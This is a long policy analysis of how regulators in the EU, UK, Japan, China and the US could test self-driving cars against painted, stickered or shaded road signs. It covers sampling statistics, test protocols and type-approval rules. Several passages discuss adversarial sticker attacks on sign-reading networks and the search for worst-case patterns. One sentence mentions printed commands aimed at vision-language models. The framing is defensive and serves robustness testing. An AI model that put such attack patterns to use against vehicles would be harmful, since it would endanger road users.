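Suppose a fleet drives past 300 altered signs 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 passes. If the result for each sign is always the same, ρ is 1 and the effective number of passes is only 300, so the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 594 and the bound is about 0.5%. Different signs can also be related, for instance when the same person has painted all the signs on a street. Repeated passes help testers study conditions that change, such as shadows, headlights and speed, but testers also need many different signs in many places.

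Tests should also count each whole drive past a sign as one encounter, rather than each picture. Counting pictures can mislead researchers about what affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that some attack designs raised the success rate by more than 20% by the usual measures, but by only about 1% once they accounted for the car's memory of signs.

Even a test with 30,000 different signs reveals little about how well a car would withstand a deliberate attack. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 possible stickers hides a stop sign from a certain car. If testers try 30,000 stickers at random, there is a 74% chance that they miss all the harmful ones. An attacker who found one could still use it repeatedly, so testers need to search for harmful stickers instead of sampling at random. If they find none, that shows only that they couldn't find a weakness with the time and access they had.

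### A protocol from existing parts

An authority could combine existing methods into a reasonable test of altered signs. It would first need to survey signs where the cars will operate. *Clear signs on inspection from EU Road Federation* (Arminas, 2024) describes the federation's free checklist for inspecting signs, which road agencies could turn into a phone app that produces reports with pictures. Surveyors would choose signs at random and record the type of sign, how much of it is covered and whether the covered part distinguishes it from other signs. They would need to return at different times of day to record shadows. If 50 of 10,000 signs had troublesome graffiti, stickers or shadows, the true rate would probably be between 1 in 160 and 1 in 280, which is accurate enough for a risk calculation.

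Testers would use the survey to make a set of real signs with paint, stickers and shade, graded from mild to severe. A panel of drivers should look at the same signs under the same conditions. If nearly all of them can read a sign, the car should respond to it correctly. If few can, requiring the car to be cautious is fairer than requiring a correct reading. The authority should keep some of the signs secret and replace them regularly, because a manufacturer could otherwise train its network on the test.

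A track test of practical size can show a failure rate below 1% for each of the three kinds of artefact. It requires about 900 different signs with no failures, which takes 150 hours at ten minutes per sign. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 for just one kind would take 5,000 hours, so evidence for rates that low has to come mainly from simulation and recorded drives.

Independent testers would then search for the artefacts that cause the most harm. They should have access to the network itself, or at least be able to submit many pictures to it. Attacks designed on public networks often fail on a production car, as the rooftop tests showed, and a manufacturer could mistake their failure for robustness. The testers should report how much work it took to find each error the car makes. They should give the details to the manufacturer and the authority, but not publish the patterns while cars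 are still vulnerable. An error should count only if the car responds correctly to the clean sign under the same conditions.

A car should pass or fail based on how it drives. At a stop sign, it should have to stop before the line without braking harshly. It should still pass if the camera misreads the sign and the map corrects the error. For a speed limit, it should have to reach a legal speed in time. Testers also need to limit unnecessary stops, or a manufacturer could pass by making its cars brake for anything red. If a car passes only because of its map, approval should require the company to keep the map up to date.

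The test should define the event as "a stop sign in shade" and require the car to handle a wide range of shadow patterns. The framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association limits evaluation to events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It recommends collecting preventable but unforeseeable events to improve later systems. If the test defined the event as a particular pattern of light under a tree, a manufacturer could try to exclude it as unforeseeable. Shade in general meets both criteria, because it is foreseeable and a careful driver can usually read a shaded sign.

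After a software update, the manufacturer should repeat the tests, because new software can misread signs that the old version read correctly. A computer can do much of this quickly by running the new software on thousands of recorded drives and listing every sign whose reading has changed. Recordings can't show how the whole car would behave, since a different decision would have changed what the camera saw next, so testers should also repeat a sample of the track tests. Recordings that the manufacturer has used for training don't count as new evidence.

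In a presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggests regulating AI through the manufacturer's management processes instead, partly to avoid special test procedures and having to re-approve updated models. Manufacturers update software often, so a full approval each time would be slow. But a well-run company can still release an update that makes its cars worse at reading shaded signs, and repeating a fixed set of tests takes little work compared with developing the update. The two approaches could work together if the company had to repeat the tests and the authority checked the results.

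Much of this protocol goes beyond what current rules require:

| Part of the protocol | Existing material | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of sign damage and shade | EU Road Federation checklist, Euro NCAP recordings | No |
| Graded set of altered signs | EU sign test, Japanese camera scenarios | No, and the EU sign test excludes damaged signs |
| Worst-case search by independent testers | Published search methods | No |
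| Pass marks for the whole car | UN track and road tests | Partly: the UN rules require tests of the ADS, but set no pass mark for altered signs |
| Retesting after updates | EU duty to keep ISA reliable for 14 years, UN rules on software updates | Partly: no rule requires a repeat of tests with altered signs |

### When there is no separate sign reader

Many of these tests assume that the car's software reports which sign it has recognised. An end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into driving decisions, may not output a box around the sign or a label such as "stop", so testers have nothing to compare with the correct answer. Engineers could train a second, small network to detect from the model's internal numbers whether it has registered a stop sign. But this only shows that the model contains the information, and the model may not use it to decide whether to stop.

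Testing the whole car is still possible, though the results are harder to interpret. An end-to-end model may stop because it recognises the sign, or because it has learned to stop at junctions with a white line across the road. Testers can separate these explanations by changing the sign and the other clues independently. Here are some invented results, with 100 drives in each case:

| Sign | Stops with the line and other clues | Stops without them |
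|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 100 | 98 |
| Altered stop sign | 100 | 55 |
| No sign | 97 | 5 |

With the other clues present, the car stops almost as often when there is no sign, so this test hardly measures sign reading. Without the clues, the car misses nearly half of the altered signs. A tester who used only an ordinary junction with a clear stop line would not discover this problem, because the altered sign would seem harmless there.

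End-to-end models also make it harder to collect enough evidence. In a conventional car, testers can examine the sign reader and the map check separately. If the reader fails on fewer than 1 in 100 altered signs, and the map check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors, both fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 altered signs. If no failures occur, testers need about 300 encounters with altered signs to confirm the reader's rate and about 300 representative misreadings to confirm the map check's. The confidence in the combined result is slightly lower than for each part. With a single network, testers may be unable to separate the two, and would then need about 30,000 failure-free encounters to show that the whole system meets the 1 in 10,000 rate.

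In a paper dated 2 October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group on automated driving to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan accepts that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and may be cheaper to introduce because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can't easily see how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

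A car that depends less on a detailed map may lose the safeguard that helps most with a defaced stop sign. If its behaviour is hard to reproduce, one successful drive past a shaded sign is weaker evidence that the next will succeed. Under proposed UN guidance, manufacturers are expected to find the root cause of any collision involving the automated driving system during their tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That will be difficult if nobody can tell whether the car misread a sign or ignored it.

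Japan proposes that the working group identify the issues, discuss whether they call for special requirements and then consider amending the rules. The proposal does not include a test. The group's second phase begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. The group has until January 2029 to submit draft amendments, but authorities may have to judge end-to-end cars before then.

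## Who approves self-driving cars in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and China?

In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and China, a manufacturer needs approval from a public authority before it can sell a new model of car. That authority could require tests of how a self-driving car responds to painted or shaded road signs. But the main international rules set no pass mark for such tests, so the outcome depends heavily on what the authority asks for.

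### From application to approval

Type approval starts when the manufacturer applies to a national authority, such as the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA) in Germany, the RDW in the Netherlands or the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) in the United Kingdom. Within the EU, the manufacturer can apply in any member state, and the others recognise the approval.

An application for approval of an automated driving system (ADS) is mostly a description of the system and the evidence that it is safe. The form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the operational design domain (ODD), the sensors, the maps and how the manufacturer chose its test scenarios. It also has an entry for the uncertainty of the results, which will be large if the manufacturer has tested only a few painted signs.

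The authority usually has a technical service, such as one of Germany's TÜV companies, examine the documents and test a representative vehicle. If the results satisfy the authority, it issues a certificate covering every car of that design. Most of these rules are based on a UN treaty, the 1958 Agreement. As *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains, the treaty also requires the authority to check, before granting approval, how the manufacturer will keep its production in line with the approved design. Such checks can find a car with the wrong camera, but not a weakness in the design itself, such as trouble reading shaded signs.

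Painted or shaded signs could come up at several points:

| Step | Who acts | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Manufacturer | It includes altered signs in its evidence, or leaves them out |
| Audit | Technical service | It asks for error rates on painted and shaded signs |
| Track and road tests | Technical service | It puts up an altered sign, or happens to drive past one |
| Decision | Approval authority | It accepts the evidence or asks for more |
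| Recognition | Authorities in other countries | They normally accept the approval without repeating the tests |
| Use on the road | Manufacturer | It reports incidents to the authority |

Recognition saves the manufacturer from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but the first authority may be the only one that asks about signs. During the negotiations on the new UN rules, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authority's powers also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could in principle apply to the authority that asks the fewest questions.

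Signs also differ between countries. In the tests by Bayzidi and colleagues, the German stop sign's unique shape seemed to make it resistant to stickers, but Japan's stop sign is a red downward-pointing triangle, a shape Japan also uses for its "slow" sign. Good results with European stop signs would therefore be weak evidence of how a car performs in Japan. In its feedback on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules, and that authorities should verify this by driving there.

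### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems that share much of their technical content. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include China and the United States. A member of that agreement is expected to begin adopting a global regulation into its national law, but it can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

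Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it takes effect around 30 January 2027, although a country that accepts it can still choose not to apply it from that date.

The rules have four main parts. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks from development until the cars leave service. It must also write a safety case and support it with simulation, track tests and road tests. The authority examines the safety management system and the safety case, and can run tests to check the manufacturer's claims. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems.

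According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of GTR 26. The draft therefore didn't set a minimum accuracy for reading signs, whether clean or defaced.

It did contain several general requirements that apply to signs. The following wording comes from Sidley and from comments on the draft by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States:

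| Requirement in the draft | What it could mean for an altered stop sign |
|---|---|
| Detect and respond to relevant objects and events | The sign is still relevant if someone has painted it |
| Comply with traffic rules where the car operates | The car has to stop even if no other vehicle is coming |
| Describe the ODD, including weather and lighting | The manufacturer has to state in what light the ADS works |
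| Drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" | If such a driver could read the sign, the car should respond to it |

The final edits before the vote mostly concerned numbering and wording, though some affected data recording and what the system does when it can't continue, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An annex to Regulation 185 lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, so an assessor can ask for evidence on each entry.

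The Alliance supports GTR 26 but objects that several of these requirements are too vague to test. Nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver performs, or how a manufacturer would show that its car performs as well. For signs, comparing the car with a panel of drivers would largely solve this problem.

The Alliance also points out that traffic laws often call for judgement. For example, it may be unclear whether a defaced sign still applies. German courts generally expect drivers to obey a sign only if they can recognise it at a glance. A stop sign with a small sticker clearly passes this test, but a speed limit sign covered in paint may not. The assessor would need to decide which altered signs the car must obey and which only call for caution.

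AAMVA (2026), an association of North American motor vehicle authorities, asked for more explicit rules requiring an ADS to recognise and obey local traffic control devices. It also asked for a way for local authorities to tell operators about temporary restrictions, which would help with the defaced temporary signs that neither the camera nor the map can deal with.

The official guidance is due for a vote in March 2027 and may arrive slightly after Regulation 185 takes effect. An authority that receives an application in February 2027 would have only a draft to work from. Some countries wanted to finish the guidance earlier, but others worried that this would disrupt their national consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the text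 of each requirement beside an explanation with examples, and it covers confirmatory tests. An example about a partly covered sign would fit this format.

### Would anyone report a missed sign?

Reporting after approval is very important for catching errors caused by shadows, because a short road test will probably miss them. But much of the reporting concerns harm. According to the Alliance, the draft of GTR 26 used thresholds such as an injury that needs medical attention or damage that requires a tow truck. A driverless car that runs a shaded stop sign on an empty road causes neither. The manufacturer might include such violations in its periodic reports on broader trends, if it detects them.

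The EU's rules on data recording have the same weakness. Regulation 2022/1426 lists the events that an ADS must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and lane changes. A car that misreads a stop sign and drives on triggers none of them. If the car then hit someone, it would record the collision, but the required data could omit a hundred earlier misreadings of the same sign.

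In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on warning signals that appear before a crash. The research tested simple measures on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

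These are good results for many crashes, but both measures need another road user nearby, so they would not detect a car running a stop sign on an empty road. Disagreements between the camera and the map would give a better early warning, as would a count of how often cars pass a mapped stop sign without stopping.

### What EU law already requires

Regulation 2022/1426 has applied in the EU since 2022. It originally covered driverless vehicles within a predefined area (such as a taxi service in one city), vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking.

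The regulation defines "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from several causes other than faults, including missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and infrastructure. This covers a stop sign in the shade of a tree. It also covers a sign marked with graffiti, since the paint can lead to a missed detection. The manufacturer has to show that it gave operational safety an "acceptable degree of consideration" during development.

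Under the performance requirements, the ADS must detect and respond to traffic signs and comply with the country's traffic rules. It must also recognise whether it is still within its ODD, which includes the intensity of the light. This helps at dusk but does little about a tree's shadow on a sign, because shadows are darkest on sunny days, when the overall light is well within the range the manufacturer designed the car for.

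The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Good performance elsewhere can therefore hide a weakness with signs, as these invented figures show:

> manually driven: 100 injury crashes per billion km, 2 of them after a missed sign  
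> automated: 60 injury crashes per billion km, 12 of them after a missed sign

The automated car has 40% fewer crashes overall but six times as many after a missed sign. It passes under the definition of unreasonable risk. An authority could still refuse approval because the car doesn't respond properly to traffic signs, but only if the authority knows about the problem, which overall crash figures would not reveal.

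The EU also limits how many such vehicles a manufacturer can register. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated parking, but other driverless vehicles remain in a small-series scheme that allows up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. At the rate roughly calculated earlier, 1,500 cars would have one dangerous event at a stop sign about every 13 days. The cap limits the damage from an undiscovered weakness in the first year, but the fleet can grow by another 1,500 cars each year.

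EU approval also doesn't determine where the cars may operate. Member states keep the right to regulate driverless vehicles in traffic and in local transport services. National law might therefore let a city with a lot of graffiti influence whether the cars operate there, even if another country's authority approved them.

### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act would suit the problem of altered signs well. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, including against errors that arise from their environment. It also mentions measures against inputs designed to make a model err, such as adversarial perturbations.

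But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The AI Act leaves them to existing vehicle law, but requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. This duty covers rules made under the same legal power as Regulation 2022/1426, so Article 15 could lead to a rule on altered signs in a future amendment to that regulation.

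For now, a manufacturer can't fail type approval for breaching Article 15. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission free to write a specific test with stickers, or to decide that a general duty to manage risks is enough. The preamble to the March 2026 amendment does not mention the AI Act.

### Driver assistance relies on the driver

Cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision go through a separate procedure, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle. The assessment combines an audit of the documents with tests on a track and on public roads, and the manufacturer has to monitor the system after approval. (The EU's test of speed limit displays is separate.)

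The regulation uses three forms of words, which set how strict each requirement is:

| Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The system "shall" | It must always meet the requirement, including in all relevant tests |
| The system "shall aim to" | It should generally succeed, but circumstances may prevent it |
| The system "shall be designed to" | The assessor mainly checks the design, because performance is hard to test directly |

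Obeying traffic rules falls into the last group. The manufacturer has to design the system to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres the system starts itself. According to the regulation, full compliance may not be achievable because the rules are complex and vary between countries, and the driver's involvement compensates for this. The driver is therefore supposed to notice if a car with driver assistance misreads a defaced sign.

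This is reasonable as long as the driver is watching, but according to the regulation, drivers supervise a system less as it gets better. If a car misreads one sign in 1,000 and its driver passes 20 signs a day, the driver sees an error about once every seven weeks, which is too rare to keep them alert. The regulation requires the car to check the driver's hands or eyes, but states that monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

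### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is adding a second decision after type approval. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

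This definition is useful for signs because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt: driving past a stop sign without stopping is an infraction even on an empty road. The authority could ask how often the car commits such infractions at painted or shaded signs, and decide whether the rate is low enough. The Act doesn't set an acceptable rate, and an average over all signs could again hide a high rate at the altered ones.

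The Act also lets the government require road authorities to provide digital information about traffic restrictions. If the authorities kept this up to date, a car could check a defaced speed limit sign against the legal limit rather than a map that a company made from camera images. The information would also help at roadworks if the authority entered the temporary limit before workers put up the sign.

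Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that the British government still has to develop secondary legislation and guidance on type approval, authorisation, operator licences and monitoring. Gardner expects Regulation 185 to play a central role in the technical requirements. If so, the most important question for road signs is whether the British guidance will add anything to the UN text.

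The VCA is also considering whether a supplier could get an ADS approved on its own, before anyone installs it in a particular car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK government and the VCA wrote in a joint paper from October 2026 that this could avoid repeated assessments but also cause problems, such as suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. Installation matters for sign recognition because a camera in a tall van sees a sign from a different angle than one in a low car. The UK government and the VCA propose validating the system in vehicles, which would allow for such differences.

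### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism approves vehicles. Japan belongs to the 1958 Agreement and helped lead the work on the new UN rules, so Regulation 185 will probably influence its approvals. A driverless service also needs permission from the public safety commission of the prefecture where it operates. The commission knows the local roads and could in principle ask about a junction where trees shade the stop sign.

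Japan approved its first Level 4 system in 2023, an approval that *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists among its references. The system drives a small, slow shuttle that follows a guide wire along a former railway line in the town of Eiheiji. Reading signs hardly matters on such a route, so the approval gives little idea of how the ministry would assess a driverless taxi in Tokyo.

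Japan has tightened its checks on manufacturers. After several carmakers admitted irregularities in their certification tests in 2024, an expert panel recommended changes. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that since 1 April 2026, the ministry has also tested samples of production vehicles after approval.

This experience is relevant to safety cases because an authority that approves a car mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence has to be able to trust that evidence. The ministry can repeat a crash test with a car taken from the factory. It could also repeat a sign-recognition test if the safety case described each sign and its lighting precisely enough. It could not check a claim such as "the system handles degraded signs" in this way.

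### China

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which models may enter the market. China has not joined the 1958 Agreement, so an approval under Regulation 185 doesn't entitle a manufacturer to sell the car there. In December 2025, the ministry approved the first two models with Level 3 systems, which drive the car in limited conditions but need a driver who can take over. Both approvals limited the function to certain speeds and roads.

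At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China already has a recommended national standard for track tests of automated driving, GB/T 41798, which includes a speed limit sign among its scenarios. Testers could easily extend such a test by repeating the drive with paint or a branch's shadow on the sign. More detailed rules could therefore make it easier for China to add a test of altered signs than for countries that rely on the UN text alone. However, manufacturers can tune their systems to a test that specifies the exact sign, distance and speed.

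### A management system for AI

All these rules treat AI as one part of a vehicle. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end models, and the UN group on AI is considering whether the technology needs rules of its own. The Dutch proposal to regulate AI through a company's processes, which this group discussed at its meeting on 26–27 October 2026, takes the form of an AI management system. GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists five areas that it would cover. For a sign reader, each could work roughly as follows:

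| Area | An example for sign recognition |
|---|---|
| Data | The company records how many painted and shaded signs its training and test data contain |
| Model development | It decides in advance how well the model must read them |
| Verification and validation | It tests the model on signs from places that it did not use in training |
| Change control | It compares each new version with the old one before release |
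| Monitoring in use | It investigates places where its cars' cameras repeatedly disagree with the map |

The Dutch proposal doesn't prescribe these examples. It would complement the management systems that manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and build on existing standards. These include ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in an organisation. Manufacturers already submit certificates for their cybersecurity and software update systems with the EU's application form, so they could submit an AI certificate in the same way.

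This proposal is strong because it deals with causes. A company that doesn't know how many shaded signs are in its data is unlikely to have a reliable sign reader. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the company knows, and can check again after every update without setting up any signs.

But a company can follow every step of the management system and still set itself a low target. It could decide that its model must read 80% of painted signs, test this carefully, document the result and release the software. Someone outside the company has to decide whether 80% is good enough, and the proposal as summarised sets no minimum. The proposal is also still only a presentation, which the UN group has not turned into a draft regulation.

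### Approval without testing a defaced sign

Supporters of process-based approval argue that fixed tests can't keep up with the technology. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) presents the view of European automotive suppliers, who helped develop the new rules and value that the rules don't favour any particular technology. Attacks on signs support this argument. A sticker test written in 2017 would have used patterns for small classifiers and missed printed commands aimed at vision-language models, whereas a duty to look for new weaknesses would cover both.

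A fixed test with only a few signs also proves little. A single sign test for all vehicles would be either too strict for a parking system that never exceeds 30 km/h or too lenient for a lorry on a motorway.

The objection to type approval is that an authority can approve a car without ever seeing it approach a defaced sign. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that if the United States adopted safety cases without independent evaluation, they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. Type approval reduces this danger because an authority reviews the evidence. But the draft of GTR 26 allowed confirmatory tests without requiring them, so the authority may still mainly review documents.

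The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, also criticises process rules. It doesn't want regulators to examine companies' internal procedures in such detail, and argues that process regulation sets no minimum level of safety. It says outside reviewers don't solve the problem, because their judgement is subjective too. Like consumer advocates, the industry wants measurable requirements.

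Confirmatory tests are better at finding a careless manufacturer than a single blind spot. Suppose a safety case covers 2,000 scenarios and an assessor picks 40 of them at random to repeat on a track:

| Scenarios in which the car would fail | Chance that the assessor finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 2% |

The assessor will almost certainly detect a car that is generally poor, but will probably approve one that fails only on painted stop signs. If the manufacturer never thought of painted signs, the 2,000 scenarios won't include them. A real assessor would choose tests by judgement instead of at random, which helps only if the assessor knows that altered signs are a likely weakness.

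An authority can combine the two approaches. The EU's 2026 rules on automated parking require a management system and a safety case, but also list basic test scenarios, such as a small object behind a curve or another vehicle with the right of way. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that suit its system, while the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios within the ODD. A similar list for vehicles on public roads could include a stop sign with paint on it and another shaded by a branch. The manufacturer could still choose between a better camera, a map or lidar, but would have to show that the car stops before it could get approval.

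## Who decides in the United States, where makers certify their own cars?

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, so no federal authority has to approve a new model before it goes on sale, even if the car drives itself. No federal standard in force includes a test of whether a car can read a road sign, clean or defaced. A company may need a state's permission to run driverless cars, but requirements vary widely by state.

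### From the maker's declaration to a recall

Self-certification has five steps:

1. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set requirements and test procedures for parts such as brakes and airbags.
2. The manufacturer works out, from its own tests and analysis, whether its car meets every standard that applies, and attaches a label to certify this.
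3. The manufacturer starts selling or operating the car.
4. NHTSA tests a sample of cars, asks manufacturers for the data behind their certifications, and investigates complaints and crashes.
5. If a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, which means telling the owners and fixing it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

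Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, went through the first four steps in 2026. Tesla certified the car itself and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day, but opening an audit doesn't take the cars off the road. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to examine the data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depends on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply to such a car.

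A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet a standard can apply for an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year, and in July 2026 it did so for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) reports. In these cases, NHTSA does look at the automated driving system (ADS) in advance. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now bases an exemption's conditions on what the ADS can currently do, and can change them later. For example, NHTSA could keep a fleet out of an area until the company has shown that its cars can handle the defaced signs there.

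But a driverless car with ordinary controls needs no exemption. Even if two robotaxis ran the same software and misread the same painted stop sign, NHTSA would review only the one without a steering wheel before it carried passengers.

### What the federal standards test

*Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) points out that the standards mostly assume a human driver. The brake standard covers how well the brakes stop a car, but not whether the software detects a stop sign. The standard on automatic emergency braking comes closest to covering this because it tests whether a car detects an obstacle and reacts, but the obstacles are vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA plans to change that standard's tests and first compliance date.

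NHTSA's July 2026 agenda also lists eight projects to adapt ten older standards to cars without drivers. Sidley Austin's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that these projects adjust existing requirements and don't create new ones for automated driving. One proposal would exempt cars without manual controls from the standards on windscreen wipers and defrosting, since no driver needs to see out. However, a camera behind the windscreen still needs clean glass.

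That leaves NHTSA's power over defects. American courts have generally taken a defect to mean a significant number of failures in normal operation. Driving past a stop sign with paint on it is normal operation in most cities, so a car that often misreads such signs could well have a defect. NHTSA would first have to find out about the misreadings, and it relies heavily on crash reports, which leave out missed signs that don't lead to a crash. From June through December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system and 787 involving driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up of such reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

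### A performance standard in preparation

In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for the ADS itself. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99). NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things an ADS must be able to do on the road, and to assess each one with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. It also plans to choose measures that predict and track safety for each competency. The entry doesn't list the competencies, so it is unclear whether obeying signs will be one of them.

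The project is at its earliest stage. The agenda set October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, which asks the public for ideas, but NHTSA doesn't appear to have published it by early December. A proposed rule, another round of comments and a final rule would still have to follow. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Sidley Austin doubts that NHTSA will finish in time.

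NHTSA's past attempts support that doubt. In its December 2020 notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, the agency was already asking how to define and assess ADS safety objectively. In January 2025, it proposed the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with an ADS, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

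New guidance may arrive sooner. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket, a public file for comments, on replacing guidance from 2017. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and combine them later. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on topics including safety cases, work zones, behavioural competencies, testing methods and obeying the laws of different jurisdictions. Damaged signs could fit into any of these, and anyone can suggest this to NHTSA until comments close on 31 July 2027. But the guidance is voluntary, so a manufacturer could ignore a chapter on damaged signs and still certify its car.

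### Could a damaged sign become an objective test?

A federal standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation stresses that a manufacturer must be able to determine for itself whether its car complies. In a 1972 case about crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court ruled that a compliance test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions and must rely on instrument measurements rather than people's opinions.

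"The car must read signs with heavy graffiti" would fail this requirement because people disagree about what counts as heavy. But NHTSA could describe the sign, the damage and the result precisely enough for any laboratory to repeat the test:

| Part of the test | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A typical stop sign | A new sign of standard size, at a set height and distance from the lane |
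| Graffiti | Heavy graffiti | Film with a published outline and colour, in a measured position |
| Shade | The shadow of a tree | A lamp and a cut-out that leave a set share of the light on a marked part of the sign |
| Result | Responds appropriately | Stops before the line from 30 mph without exceeding a set braking force |

NHTSA plans something similar for its rear visibility standard, which uses test cylinders behind the car. For cars without human drivers, NHTSA would set requirements for detecting the cylinders. A sign with a standard piece of film on it could serve the same purpose for TSR. NHTSA couldn't ask a panel of drivers to judge each result, but it could use one while writing the standard to choose damage that leaves signs readable to people.

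The harder problem is choosing between fixed and random damage. If NHTSA publishes a few exact patterns, the results will be fairly repeatable, but a manufacturer can train its network on those patterns. If NHTSA draws new patterns for each test, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose a car misreads 1% of the possible patterns and has to pass ten random ones:

> chance of passing = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%  
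> chance that two such tests of the same car give different results = 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 18%

A manufacturer could therefore test its car honestly, certify it, and then see it fail NHTSA's test. Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. That also rules out using secret signs to make a test hard to game.

Federal standards sometimes deal with variation by requiring the car to pass anywhere within a range, such as at any speed between two limits. A range of speeds is easy to cover because a car that stops well from 20 and 40 mph will probably stop well from 30. Neural networks are less predictable between test points. A plain sticker with 400 possible positions, 10 sizes, 12 angles and 5 colours gives 240,000 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all on a track would take about four and a half years without a break. The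 manufacturer would have to rely on simulation, and might still miss the combination that NHTSA chooses to test.

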